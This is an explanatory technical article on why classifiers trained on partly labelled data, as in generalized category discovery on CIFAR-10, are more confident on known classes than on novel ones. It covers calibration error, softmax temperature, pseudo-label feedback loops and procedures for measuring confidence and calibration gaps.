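# Why classifiers trained on partly labelled data are more confident in known classes than in novel ones, and how to correct it

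## Known classes, novel classes and what a confidence score means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a set of classes. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples. Labels are expensive, so researchers often label only part of a dataset and train the program on the unlabelled rest as well. This is called semi-supervised learning, and it usually assumes that the labelled part contains examples of every class.

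That assumption fails whenever the data includes a class with no labelled examples. *Open-World Semi-Supervised Learning* (Cao, Brbić and Leskovec, 2021) gives the example of biologists who label the cell types they know and then apply a model to new tissue, where some cells belong to types they haven't labelled. A known class (also called a seen, old or base class) has some labelled examples, while a novel class appears only in the unlabelled data.

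Classifiers trained on partly labelled data are usually more confident about inputs from known classes than about inputs from novel ones. This difference is easy to misread, because a low confidence score may be a fault or may be right for a harder input.

### One dataset in detail

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the task of that name, uses the first five classes by index as the known ones. *Neighborhood Contrastive Learning for Novel Class Discovery* (2021) lists these as airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer, which leaves dog, frog, horse, ship and truck as novel. Half the images in each known class keep their labels, and all the other images are unlabelled. This gives 12,500 labelled images from five classes and 37,500 unlabelled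 images from all ten, according to *Parametric Classification for Generalized Category Discovery* (Wen, Zhao and Qi, 2022). The split is still standard, and *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it unchanged.

Half the classes are known, but only a third of the unlabelled images belong to them. Wang and colleagues give a formula for this share that holds when all classes are equally large before the split. With $C$ for numbers of classes, $N_l$ for labelled images and $N_u$ for unlabelled ones,

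$$p_{\text{known}}=\frac{\frac{C_{\text{known}}}{C_{\text{known}}+C_{\text{novel}}}(N_l+N_u)-N_l}{N_u}=\frac{25{,}000-12{,}500}{37{,}500}=\frac13 .$$

In CIFAR-10, each known class makes up 6.7% of the unlabelled images and each novel class 13.3%. An instruction to "expect equal class sizes" is therefore wrong for the unlabelled images, although it is right for the dataset as a whole. Other benchmarks are unbalanced even as a whole. In Herbarium 19, a set of plant specimens, 341 of the 683 classes are known, but class sizes differ so much that the number of known classes is a poor guide to how many images belong to them.

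The model trains on all 50,000 images. Researchers then grade it on the same 37,500 unlabelled ones, using the labels they had hidden.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

The last layer of a neural network gives each class a raw score, the logit. The softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j/T}} .$$

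The temperature $T$ is 1 in the plain softmax. The model predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that $p_k$ is its confidence.

Suppose a network with three outputs gives cat a logit of 4, dog 3 and frog 1. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (rounded), so the network predicts cat with confidence 0.71. The confidence falls to 0.55 at $T=2$ and rises to 0.88 at $T=0.5$, but the prediction is still cat. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that no linear adjustment of the logits other than this scaling leaves every prediction unchanged. They write the scaling as multiplication by an inverse temperature $\beta=1/T$.

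Confidence therefore depends partly on the temperature, which is a design choice. Wen and colleagues compute their logits as cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, and divide them by a temperature of 0.1. If one class leads another by 0.1 in similarity, the odds favour it by $e^{1}$, about 2.7 to 1. At a temperature of 0.04, the same lead gives $e^{2.5}$, about 12 to 1.

Both temperatures occur in the same training run because the model trains on pseudo-labels, which are labels it assigns to unlabelled examples. A pseudo-label can be hard, naming one class, or soft, giving a probability for each class. Wen and colleagues use soft ones. They make two randomly altered copies of an image, compute a prediction from one copy at the lower temperature (which starts at 0.07 and reaches 0.04 after 30 passes through the data), and train the model to reproduce that sharper prediction from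 the other copy. If the most probable class in the prediction is wrong, this trains the model to be more confident in the wrong class.

A class prior is the assumed or estimated share of the data that belongs to each class. Training can use it as a target for the model's average prediction. Cao and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the average softmax output over all images, labelled and unlabelled, moves away from a prior. They consider knowing the true prior a strong assumption in most applications, so in their experiments they push the average towards equal shares. The classes in CIFAR-10 as a whole are in fact equal in size.

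### Calibration

A confidence of 0.8 ought to mean something. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p \quad\text{for every } p .$$

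With finitely many images, hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error over $n$ predictions is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| ,$$

where acc is the fraction of correct predictions in a bin and conf the mean confidence there. Here is an invented case with 1,000 predictions.

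| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.94 | 0.84 | +0.10 |

The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.07. Keeping the signs of the errors gives −0.02 + 0.05 = 0.03, which equals the overall mean confidence (0.78) minus the overall accuracy (0.75). The signed figure is smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel.

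*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) defines the calibration error at a given confidence level as confidence minus accuracy, so a positive value means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Some papers subtract confidence from accuracy instead. The paper cites a network whose confidence on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, averages 87% while its accuracy is 72%, giving a signed error of 15 points. Guo and colleagues report a binned error of 15.0% for the same kind of network, as one would expect if nearly every bin were overconfident.

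Two limits of the measure matter for novel classes. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021) stress that calibration is a local property, so a single figure for a whole dataset is an aggregate, and the binned estimate changes with the choice of bins. Their paper, *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, also distinguishes calibration of the confidence, which covers only the winning class, from stricter notions that cover the other classes' probabilities too. A classifier can have well-calibrated confidence and still divide the remaining probability badly between known and novel classes.

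It is also harder to define a correct prediction for novel classes. Training on labelled cats ties one output to cats, but an output for a novel class is only a cluster number. Researchers therefore use Hungarian matching, an algorithm that pairs predicted clusters with true classes one to one so that as many examples as possible count as correct. Any accuracy for novel classes, and so any calibration error for them, depends on that pairing.

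### Two faults called overconfidence

A closed head is a final layer with outputs for known classes only. On the CIFAR-10 split it has five outputs, and none of them is right for a frog. Since the five probabilities add up to one, at least one known class gets 0.2 or more. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so confidence can be high even when all five logits are low. For example, if a frog photograph gives bird a logit of −4 and the other four classes −9 each, the confidence in bird is 0.97. Raising the temperature to 5 lowers that confidence to 0.40, but the predicted class is still bird.

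In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), Bendale and Boult blamed this closed nature of the softmax and proposed a replacement, OpenMax. It adds an output for "unknown" and uses the scores just before the softmax to estimate whether an input is far from the known training data. OpenMax could reject some "fooling images", which a network classifies with high confidence although they do not show the predicted class.

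An open head has outputs for novel classes as well as known ones, ten in all for CIFAR-10. It has an output available for frogs, a novel class, so it labels a frog as a bird only when the bird output scores higher. Assigning a novel-class input to a known class is a false-known error, and the reverse is a false-novel error. Open heads often favour the known outputs, which are trained directly on labels. Wen and colleagues tested UNO+, an older method with an open head, on the unlabelled images of CIFAR-10 and found 98.3% accuracy on known classes against 53.8% on novel ones. Two thirds of those images belong to novel classes, so the overall accuracy was 68.6%. UNO+ assigned some of the misclassified novel images to the wrong novel class, but across their tests it was especially prone to false-known errors.

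Classifiers do not always lean towards known classes. SimGCD, the method that Wen and colleagues proposed, reached 95.1% on known classes and 98.1% on novel classes of the same data. ProtoGCD, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues compare, did much better on novel classes (98.9%) than on known ones (81.9%).

Papers use "overconfidence" for both faults, but the remedies have little in common. A closed head needs an extra output for novel classes or a rule for rejecting inputs. An open head already has outputs for novel classes, so a correction has to change how its outputs compete.

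### What the task asks for

Which fault matters depends on what the model should do with the frog. In open-set recognition, the model trains on labelled known classes and should reject the frog as unknown at test time. He, Liu and Han (2025) point out in *Category Discovery* that the task does not include sorting the rejected images.

In open-set semi-supervised learning, the frogs are already present in the unlabelled training data, but the aim is still a good classifier for the five known classes. Most methods try to detect such outliers and keep them out of training, which *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) calls the major trend in the field. Others use the outliers, for instance as one additional class. According to *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), strict filtering also removes difficult images of known classes, while a catch-all class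 can make training work against the supervised objective. Filters often use confidence to decide what to remove. CaliMatch, a 2025 method reviewed in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026), calibrates both the classifier and the detector of unknown classes. The same paper criticises CaliMatch and its predecessors for assuming balanced classes, and finds that they do poorly when the unlabelled data is imbalanced.

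In open-world semi-supervised learning, a model must group the frogs together and separate them from the dogs, while still classifying the unlabelled cats as cats. *Towards Realistic Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) contrasts this with the simpler objective of ignoring novel classes. Work by He and colleagues treats it as equivalent to generalized category discovery. Cao and colleagues tested a two-step approach on CIFAR-10, using FixMatch, a standard semi-supervised method, to reject novel examples and then clustering the rejects. This got 71.5% on known classes and 50.4% on novel ones, even though they used the true split to help set the rejection threshold. Their own open-head method, ORCA, reached 88.2% and 90.4%.

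### Three quantities to keep apart

Write $c$ for mean confidence and $a$ for accuracy, each within one group of images. The confidence gap is $c_{\text{known}}-c_{\text{novel}}$. The calibration gap is the difference between the two groups' calibration errors, $(c_{\text{known}}-a_{\text{known}})-(c_{\text{novel}}-a_{\text{novel}})$. (Guo and colleagues use "calibration gap" for something else, the difference between confidence and accuracy within one bin.) Rearranging gives

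$$\text{confidence gap}=\text{calibration gap}+(a_{\text{known}}-a_{\text{novel}}) .$$

A confidence gap does not prove that a classifier is miscalibrated. UNO+ is 44.5 points more accurate on known classes than on novel ones, so if its confidence matched its accuracy in both groups, its confidence gap would also be 44.5 points. Closing that gap without improving the accuracy would create a calibration gap of the same size.

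The third quantity is the share of images that the model assigns to known classes, compared with the true share. Three hypothetical classifiers on the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, where the true share is 33.3%, show that the assigned share can be wrong independently of the other two quantities.

| Classifier | Known: confidence, accuracy | Novel: confidence, accuracy | Confidence gap | Calibration gap | Predicted known share |
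|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.25 | 0 | 33.3% |
| B | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.75 | 0 | −0.15 | 33.3% |
| C | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 46.7% |

A and B make mistakes only within a group, such as labelling a cat as a deer or a frog as a dog, so the proportion of images they assign to each group is correct however many such mistakes they make. If B gives every image a confidence of 0.80, its expected calibration error is zero even though it is underconfident on one group and overconfident on the other. This happens because novel images outnumber known ones two to one, which makes B's accuracy over all 37,500 images exactly 0.80.

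C has no gap of either kind, but it assigns 17,500 images to the known classes, which contain only 12,500. All 5,000 of its mistakes on novel images are false-known errors, while its 2,500 mistakes on known images stay among the known classes. The proportions of images assigned to known and novel classes depend on which classes the wrong answers fall in, and confidence and accuracy don't measure that.

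## Why training makes a classifier more confident in known classes

The final layer of an open head starts with random weights, so at first no output has a systematic advantage. Training on the labels then favours the outputs for known classes, because of the loss that nearly all these classifiers minimise.

### What a label does to the logits

That loss is cross-entropy. Write $q_k$ for the share that the target gives to class $k$ and $p_k$ for the predicted probability. The loss is $L=-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$. In the softmax at $T=1$, $\log p_k=z_k-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the targets add up to one, so

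$$L=-\sum_k q_k z_k+\log\sum_j e^{z_j},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=p_j-q_j .$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, which means that logit $j$ rises in proportion to $q_j-p_j$. Call this the push on output $j$. (A temperature other than 1 divides every push by $T$.)

A label is a one-hot target, with $q=1$ for the true class and 0 for the rest. The earlier prediction was cat 0.71, dog 0.26 and frog 0.04. If the photograph is labelled cat, the pushes are +0.29 on cat, −0.26 on dog and −0.04 on frog. The push on cat is still 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99, and it reaches zero only at a confidence of exactly 1. That would require cat's logit to have an infinite lead over the others, so each further pass through the labelled images widens the lead a little.

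Some classifier heads use cosine similarities as logits, which limits how far the largest logit can exceed the others. With ten classes and no rescaling, the confidence of such a head could never exceed 45%. In ORCA, Cao and colleagues multiply the similarities by 10, so the confidence can get close to 100% again.

A large network can drive its confidence towards 1 on every labelled training photograph, because the photographs differ from one another and each has a single label. Its confidence also rises on unlabelled cats whose features are similar to those of the labelled cats. One-hot labels alone don't force this overconfidence. If the network couldn't tell ten photographs apart, and seven were labelled cat and three dog, training would bring its confidence in cat to 0.7 for all ten.

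The loss on labelled images never raises the classifier's outputs for novel classes. Cao and colleagues write that this loss updates the known classes and not the novel ones. That is exactly true if the softmax in the loss covers only the known outputs. If it covers all outputs, the novel ones have a target of 0, so training on any labelled image lowers them.

Novel outputs can therefore rise only through the unlabelled images, whose targets the model has to supply itself. Suppose it uses its own prediction as a soft pseudo-label. Then $q=p$, the push is zero, and a frog to which the model gives 40% for some novel output stays at 40%. This is why many methods sharpen the pseudo-label. If the prediction uses temperature $T_p$ and the pseudo-label a lower $T_q$, then

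$$q_k=\frac{p_k^{\,r}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,r}},\qquad r=\frac{T_p}{T_q} .$$

SimGCD ends training with temperatures of 0.1 and 0.04, so $r = 0.1/0.04 = 2.5$. A sharpened pseudo-label gives the leading class a higher probability than the classifier currently does, which restores the push towards high confidence even when that class is wrong.

The table shows the push on the largest output of a ten-output head when the other nine are equal and the pseudo-label comes from the same prediction.

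| Target | Leading output at 0.11 | At 0.60 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, or hard pseudo-label, naming the leading class | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Soft pseudo-label, not sharpened | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft pseudo-label, sharpened with $r=2.5$ | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Early in training, when the prediction is nearly uniform across classes, the gradient from a label is about fifty times as large as the gradient from a sharpened pseudo-label. By the time the leading class has a probability of 0.60, the two gradients are almost equal. Labels therefore favor the known classes mainly early in training. A method that uses sharpened pseudo-labels can later become similarly confident in novel classes, provided the correct class comes to have the highest predicted probability on novel images.

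### Known classes form clusters first

Whether the network comes to favour the right class depends on what happens while it has learned more about the known classes than the novel ones. Cao and colleagues argue that it learns features for known classes sooner, so images of a known class form a tight cluster while images of a novel class are still scattered. Their method then makes mistakes that favour the known classes.

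ORCA has no ready-made target for an unlabelled image. In each batch it finds the image with the most similar features and trains the two to get the same prediction, by minimising $-\log\sum_k p_k p'_k$, where $p$ and $p'$ are the predictions for the pair. Differentiating this gives a push of the same form as before, with the target

$$q_k=\frac{p_k\,p'_k}{\sum_j p_j\,p'_j}$$

for both images. Suppose a frog photograph gets 0.4 for bird and 0.6 for a novel output. Frogs are still scattered, so its nearest neighbour in the batch may well be a bird, with 0.95 for bird. The shared target is then 0.93 for bird. The frog gets a push of 0.53 towards bird, while the bird photograph's own prediction barely moves. Had the neighbour been another frog with the same 0.4 and 0.6, the push towards the novel output would have been only 0.09. In a mismatched pair, the more confident image sets the target,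 and early in training that is usually the one from the known class.

ORCA slows the learning of known classes by adding a margin to the labelled loss. Without the margin, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 55.2% for known classes and 32.0% for novel ones. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 80.4% and 43.7%. The gap nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 87.6% and 86.6%. Batch size may partly explain this difference between datasets. In a batch of 512 images, each image has about fifty others of its own class to pair with in CIFAR-10, but only about four in CIFAR-100.

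The training curves for CIFAR-100 also fit this account. Without the margin, accuracy on known classes rose sharply early in training, while uncertainty on novel classes never fell. Cao and colleagues interpret this uncertainty as a measure of how scattered a class is, but they compute it as one minus the average confidence. The curves therefore show the confidence gap directly and are only indirect evidence that the clusters are loose.

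Labels favour the known classes, but they also improve accuracy on novel ones, because the features that the network learns from labelled classes are useful for both. When Cao and colleagues removed the labelled loss, accuracy on the novel classes of CIFAR-100 fell to 13.4%.

*Bridging the Gap* (Ye, Gan and colleagues, 2023) reports the same lag on CIFAR-100 and describes novel images as prone to "underconfidence". Its evidence is that the model learns novel classes more slowly. This explains why confidence in those classes is low, but does not show that it is lower than the model's accuracy on them.

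Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2026) examined the features more directly in *The Devil Is in Gradient Entanglement*. They took the main directions along which known-class features vary in SimGCD, and calculated how much of the squared length of the novel-class features lies along them. The share rose sharply early in training and stayed high. Their explanation is that gradients from labels point in similar directions, while gradients from unlabelled images scatter, so the gradients from labels dominate and pull novel images towards the known classes.

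The drift is plausible, but the measure doesn't distinguish harmful overlap from useful sharing. For example, a direction that separates furry animals from smooth ones helps identify both cats and dogs. SimGCD also does well on the novel classes of CIFAR-10, so a large overlap doesn't necessarily lead to false-known errors.

### How low confidence can sustain itself

The head start explains why novel classes lag at first, but not why they stay behind. For that, the same team proposes a self-reinforcing loop in an earlier paper, *Open-World Deepfake Attribution via Confidence-Aware Asymmetric Learning* (Zheng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), first posted in December 2025. The paper's task is to identify which program produced a manipulated or synthetic face, with labelled examples for only some of the programs.

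Zheng and colleagues analyse a baseline called CPL, from *Contrastive Pseudo Learning for Open-World DeepFake Attribution* (2023). CPL chooses pseudo-labels by Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which adds random noise to the log-probabilities and favours the class with the highest result. In the simplified form they analyse, CPL draws one class at random according to the model's predicted probabilities. It then weights the loss by the probability of the drawn class.

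Labels cover only known classes, so early in training the classifier favours those classes and gives novel images low probabilities spread almost evenly across classes. Pseudo-labels drawn at random from these probabilities are mostly wrong. They hinder the classifier from learning the novel classes, so its predictions for novel images stay poor and the next pseudo-labels are no more accurate.

Zheng and colleagues observed that novel images got lower and flatter confidence than known ones under CPL. CPL also produced more wrong pseudo-labels among low-confidence novel images than their own training method did. Both observations fit the loop, but they would also arise if the novel images were simply harder to classify, since that could cause both low confidence and wrong pseudo-labels. The appendix derives the loop's steps in an attempt to give it stronger support.

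It states the first step, that known classes gain an early advantage, without proving it. The gradient above gives a reason for this advantage, and the experiments with CPL show how large the effect can be. A network trained only on labelled faces classified 99.96% of known-class images correctly, compared with 40.96% of novel-class images.

For the second step, the chance that a random draw is wrong is $1-p_{\text{true}}$. If the true class has the highest probability, 0.3, picking the most probable class always gives the right pseudo-label, while a random draw is wrong 70% of the time. Zheng and colleagues infer that pseudo-labels with a weight below some $\tau$ are wrong with a probability above $1-\tau$. That holds if the predictions are calibrated, but not in general. For example, if a wrong class has probability 0.8 and the right one 0.2, every draw with a weight below 0.5 is correct.

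The third step is the one that should close the loop. If the draw is class $c$, the push on output $j$ is $p_c(1-p_j)$ when $j=c$ and $-p_c\,p_j$ otherwise. Averaged over all possible draws, it is

$$p_j\Bigl(p_j-\sum_k p_k^2\Bigr).$$

The logits of classes with a probability above $\sum_k p_k^2$ rise and the others fall, which Zheng and colleagues call "rich get richer". The weight causes this effect. Without it, the average update to logit $j$ is $p_j-p_j=0$, and the random sampling only makes the logits fluctuate.

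The formula doesn't support the appendix's further claim that a novel image's highest probability falls, making the next pseudo-label even less reliable. The highest probability is always at least $\sum_k p_k^2$, so its logit never falls, and no other logit rises by more. On average the update raises confidence, though possibly in the wrong class.

The formula supports a difference in how quickly predictions change. For the three predictions in the table above, the average push on the leading output is 0.001, 0.13 and 0.04. A nearly flat prediction barely changes, while one with a clear favourite changes quickly. The gap can then widen because the classifier becomes confident on known images sooner, even if its confidence on novel ones doesn't fall. The calculation treats each image separately. In a real network, two faces from the same unlabelled program may get different pseudo-labels,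 so their updates to the shared weights partly cancel. That could keep confidence in novel classes low, but the appendix doesn't derive this effect.

The error rate of $1-p_{\text{true}}$ depends on Gumbel-Softmax because it describes random draws, but the early advantage does not. Self-reinforcement needs only a target that favours the class already in the lead, which sharpened or hard pseudo-labels also provide.

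The CPL paper compares different kinds of pseudo-labels. Without any, the classifier got 68.2% of novel images right. Hard pseudo-labels, which name the most probable class, lowered this to 65.6%. Randomly drawn pseudo-labels without the weight left it at 68.3%, roughly as expected if their average push is zero, and adding the weight raised it to 71.9%. Accuracy on known classes stayed between 96% and 98% throughout. Random sampling therefore cannot be the main cause of the problem, at least on this benchmark, because always picking the most probable class did more harm to the novel classes.

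### What a closed head cannot express

A closed head has no novel outputs that could lag behind. If it trains on labelled images alone, frogs play no part in its training, and its confidence on a frog depends on how the network extrapolates. The overall level of the logits might have helped, but the softmax ignores it, as in the earlier example of the frog with five low logits. A constant $a$ added to every logit cancels out:

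$$\frac{e^{z_k+a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+a}}=\frac{e^{a}e^{z_k}}{e^{a}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

*Revisiting Unknowns* (Zong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the logits [0, 5, 0, 0] and [−5, 0, −5, −5]. If logits measure evidence, the first input has strong evidence for the second class and the second input has none for any class. Yet both get a confidence of $e^5/(e^5+3)=0.98$. The paper proposes adding 1 to each exponential before normalising, which changes the confidences to 0.96 and 0.40. The paper incorrectly reports the original confidence as 0.88 and the modified ones as 0.60 and 0.38.

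Training doesn't correct the problem, because cross-entropy depends on the logits only through the softmax output. Its negative gradients with respect to the logits, $q_j-p_j$, sum to zero over all outputs, so giving familiar images higher logits overall than unfamiliar ones does not in itself reduce the loss.

However, shift invariance does not explain why one logit would be five points higher than the others on an input unlike anything in the training data.

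### Far from the training data, and close to it

One explanation applies to ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling up almost any input eventually drives such a network's confidence to 1.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, within each of which every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves away from the origin and, because the number of regions is finite, eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, logit $k$ equals $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed, so the lead of the class with the largest $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ grows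 linearly with $\alpha$. With two classes and a lead of $0.5\alpha-3$, for example, the confidence is 0.88 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.999 at $\alpha=20$. The only condition is that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region, which trained networks can be expected to meet.

With a higher temperature, the confidence still approaches 1 far from the training data, only more slowly. A network whose logits depend on the distance to training examples avoids this, because its probabilities become nearly equal far away. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that averaging over a Gaussian distribution of weights also helps when there are two classes, because the confidence approaches a limit below 1. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) adds that this limit need not be the ideal one half.

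The theorem has limited bearing on photographs, as Hein and colleagues point out, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can scale a photograph up indefinitely. Their experiments are more relevant to novel classes. They trained two networks on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, one of which they also trained to give low confidence on noise, and measured each network's average confidence on other images.

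| Images | Ordinary training | Also trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |

The ordinary network is, as usual, more confident on the known classes (CIFAR-10) than on the novel ones (CIFAR-100), but the confidence gap of 0.185 is too small to be of much use as a filter. A threshold that keeps 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also keeps 71.5% of those from CIFAR-100.

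The extra training lowered confidence on noise to 0.1, the lowest possible value with ten outputs, and sharply lowered it on house numbers too. It had no effect on CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 and shows the same sort of everyday things. A remedy aimed at inputs far from the training data doesn't address the cause of the network's confidence on these photographs.

Networks trained on handwritten digits show a similar pattern. An ordinary network had an average confidence of 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on noise. Training the network to have low confidence on noise reduced its confidence on clothing to 0.24, but on letters only to 0.75, because some letters look like digits, as "O" looks like zero.

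Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, base their explanation on this resemblance. When an unknown class shares features with a known one, its inputs fall in the same part of the feature space and get the same high confidence. They tested a detector that adds random noise to the network's weights and records how much the predictions change. It separated known from unknown inputs well when the classes did not overlap, but much less well when they did. So overlap makes novel inputs hard to detect, even with a signal other than softmax confidence.

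If the known classes overlap, images of known classes also get low confidence, so a low score no longer points to a novel class. Softmax confidence does "reasonably well" at flagging unfamiliar inputs when the training classes are easy to tell apart, according to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024). The review bases this on *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), which studied standard datasets with such classes.

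### Labels or similarity?

Resemblance between classes could also explain much of an open head's behaviour, in which case the missing labels would matter less than the previous explanations imply. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 without any novel classes, using four labelled images for each of the ten classes and the same number of unlabelled images in every class. The pseudo-labels still heavily favoured some classes, especially early in training, and the skew persisted.

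Wang, Wu and colleagues found the same imbalance in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, when it classified ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. It assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times as many as belong there. They attribute the imbalance mostly to similarity between classes. FixMatch often mistook ships for planes, and the ImageNet classes that CLIP predicted least often tended to closely resemble other classes. They describe a feedback loop here too, in which a model trained on its own mistakes makes more of the same ones.

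A self-reinforcing skew is therefore not proof that missing labels started it. The two explanations are especially hard to separate on CIFAR-10 because the standard split puts similar-looking classes on opposite sides, with airplane and cat among the known classes and ship and dog among the novel ones. Either explanation could account for a model mistaking a ship for an airplane. The model also learns some known classes faster than others, and the presence of labels alone cannot explain that difference. Ye and colleagues criticise ORCA's margin for holding all known classes back equally despite it.

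Still, similarity alone doesn't explain why a classifier is more confident in known classes as a group, and results from ORCA suggest that labels have a separate effect. ORCA's margin changes only the labelled loss, not how similar the images are. On the ImageNet subset, the margin raised accuracy on novel classes from 43.7% to 72.1% and reduced the accuracy gap between known and novel classes from 36.7 points to 17.0.

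The other result comes from the deepfake benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, which covers 40 programs. Twenty kept their known or novel status from an older benchmark, and the researchers assigned the twenty new ones at random, which should prevent the novel side from systematically getting the harder or more easily confused classes. CPL still scored 96.2% on known classes and 64.3% on novel ones. This result is only suggestive, because the scores cover old and new programs together and come from a single random assignment, and because grouping images without labels is a harder task in any case.

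Both causes probably operate. Labels make the model favor known classes, and similarity determines which novel classes it misclassifies most and which known class it assigns them to. Swapping which half of CIFAR-10 is labelled would be a cleaner test. If labels are the cause, a model trained with labels for ships but not for airplanes should mistake airplanes for ships. If it still mistook ships for airplanes, similarity would be the better explanation.

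## Measuring confidence and calibration for known and novel classes

Measuring the confidence gap requires knowing which images belong to novel classes, and measuring calibration also requires those images' true labels. Benchmarks include these labels, but people who apply a model to new data, like the biologists with unlabelled cell types, don't have them. They can still estimate both quantities by treating some known classes as novel.

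### Stand-ins for novel classes

Suppose the biologists have labels for ten cell types. They could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside test images of all ten types before training.
2. Pick three types as stand-ins, remove the labels from their remaining images and add those images to the unlabelled pool.
3. Train the model in the usual way, with seven known types.
4. Use Hungarian matching on half of the test images to pair the novel outputs with the three stand-ins. Keep the other half for scoring.
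5. Split the scored images by their true group. For each group, report the number of images, mean confidence, accuracy and calibration error, both signed and binned.
6. Repeat with other stand-ins and other random seeds.

Hungarian matching picks the pairing with the highest accuracy, so scoring the same images would slightly overstate accuracy on the stand-ins and hide some overconfidence. (It can also hide errors of another kind, which the next section covers.)

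Repeating the procedure matters because the result depends on the choice of stand-ins. In CIFAR-10, for example, a model trained with labels for dogs but not cats has an obvious class to confuse cats with, which it lacks if dogs are unlabelled too. Rotating the stand-ins lets every class serve as both known and novel, which comes close to the label-swapping test suggested above.

The estimate has two weaknesses. The stand-ins are types that somebody chose to label, perhaps because they were common or easy to recognise, so the truly novel types may be harder to classify. Also, the tested model has seven known types, while the biologists will probably use one with ten.

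Models are usually tested on the same unlabelled images they were trained on, and the results can differ from those on new images. Training on its own pseudo-labels may have raised a model's confidence in its predictions for the training images.

### Entropy and margin

Confidence uses only the largest probability, while entropy, $H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, uses all of them. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log K$ when $K$ classes share it equally, so researchers often plot $-H$ so that higher values mean more confidence. The top-two margin is the largest probability minus the second largest. Two predictions over ten classes show that these measures can disagree.

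| Prediction | Confidence | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40 and eight classes at 0.0125 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 and nine classes at 0.056 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 0.44 |

The top prediction is more certain than the bottom one by entropy but less certain by margin, and the two are tied on confidence. A frog that looks like a bird might produce the top prediction, and an image that resembles nothing in particular might produce the bottom one. If the classifier is more certain about known classes on all three measures, the gap doesn't depend on which measure is used.

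Only confidence can be compared with accuracy, however, since no accuracy corresponds to an entropy of 1.15. Entropies from different datasets aren't directly comparable either, because the maximum entropy rises with the number of classes, from 2.3 with ten classes to 5.3 with 200.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a classifier has a mean confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.90 on 100 test images from known classes, and a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.50 on 100 from novel classes. Its calibration errors, measured as mean confidence minus accuracy, are +0.02 and +0.20. The classifier is 22 percentage points less confident on the novel images but much more overconfident, because its accuracy is 40 points lower. Raising its mean confidence on novel images to 0.92 would close the confidence gap but increase its overconfidence on those images to 42 points.

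Opposite errors in the two groups can also cancel, as they did for classifier B in the first section. If every prediction has a confidence of 0.80, and accuracy is 0.90 on known images and 0.70 on novel ones, the separate errors are −0.10 and +0.10. If the groups are the same size, the pooled error is zero.

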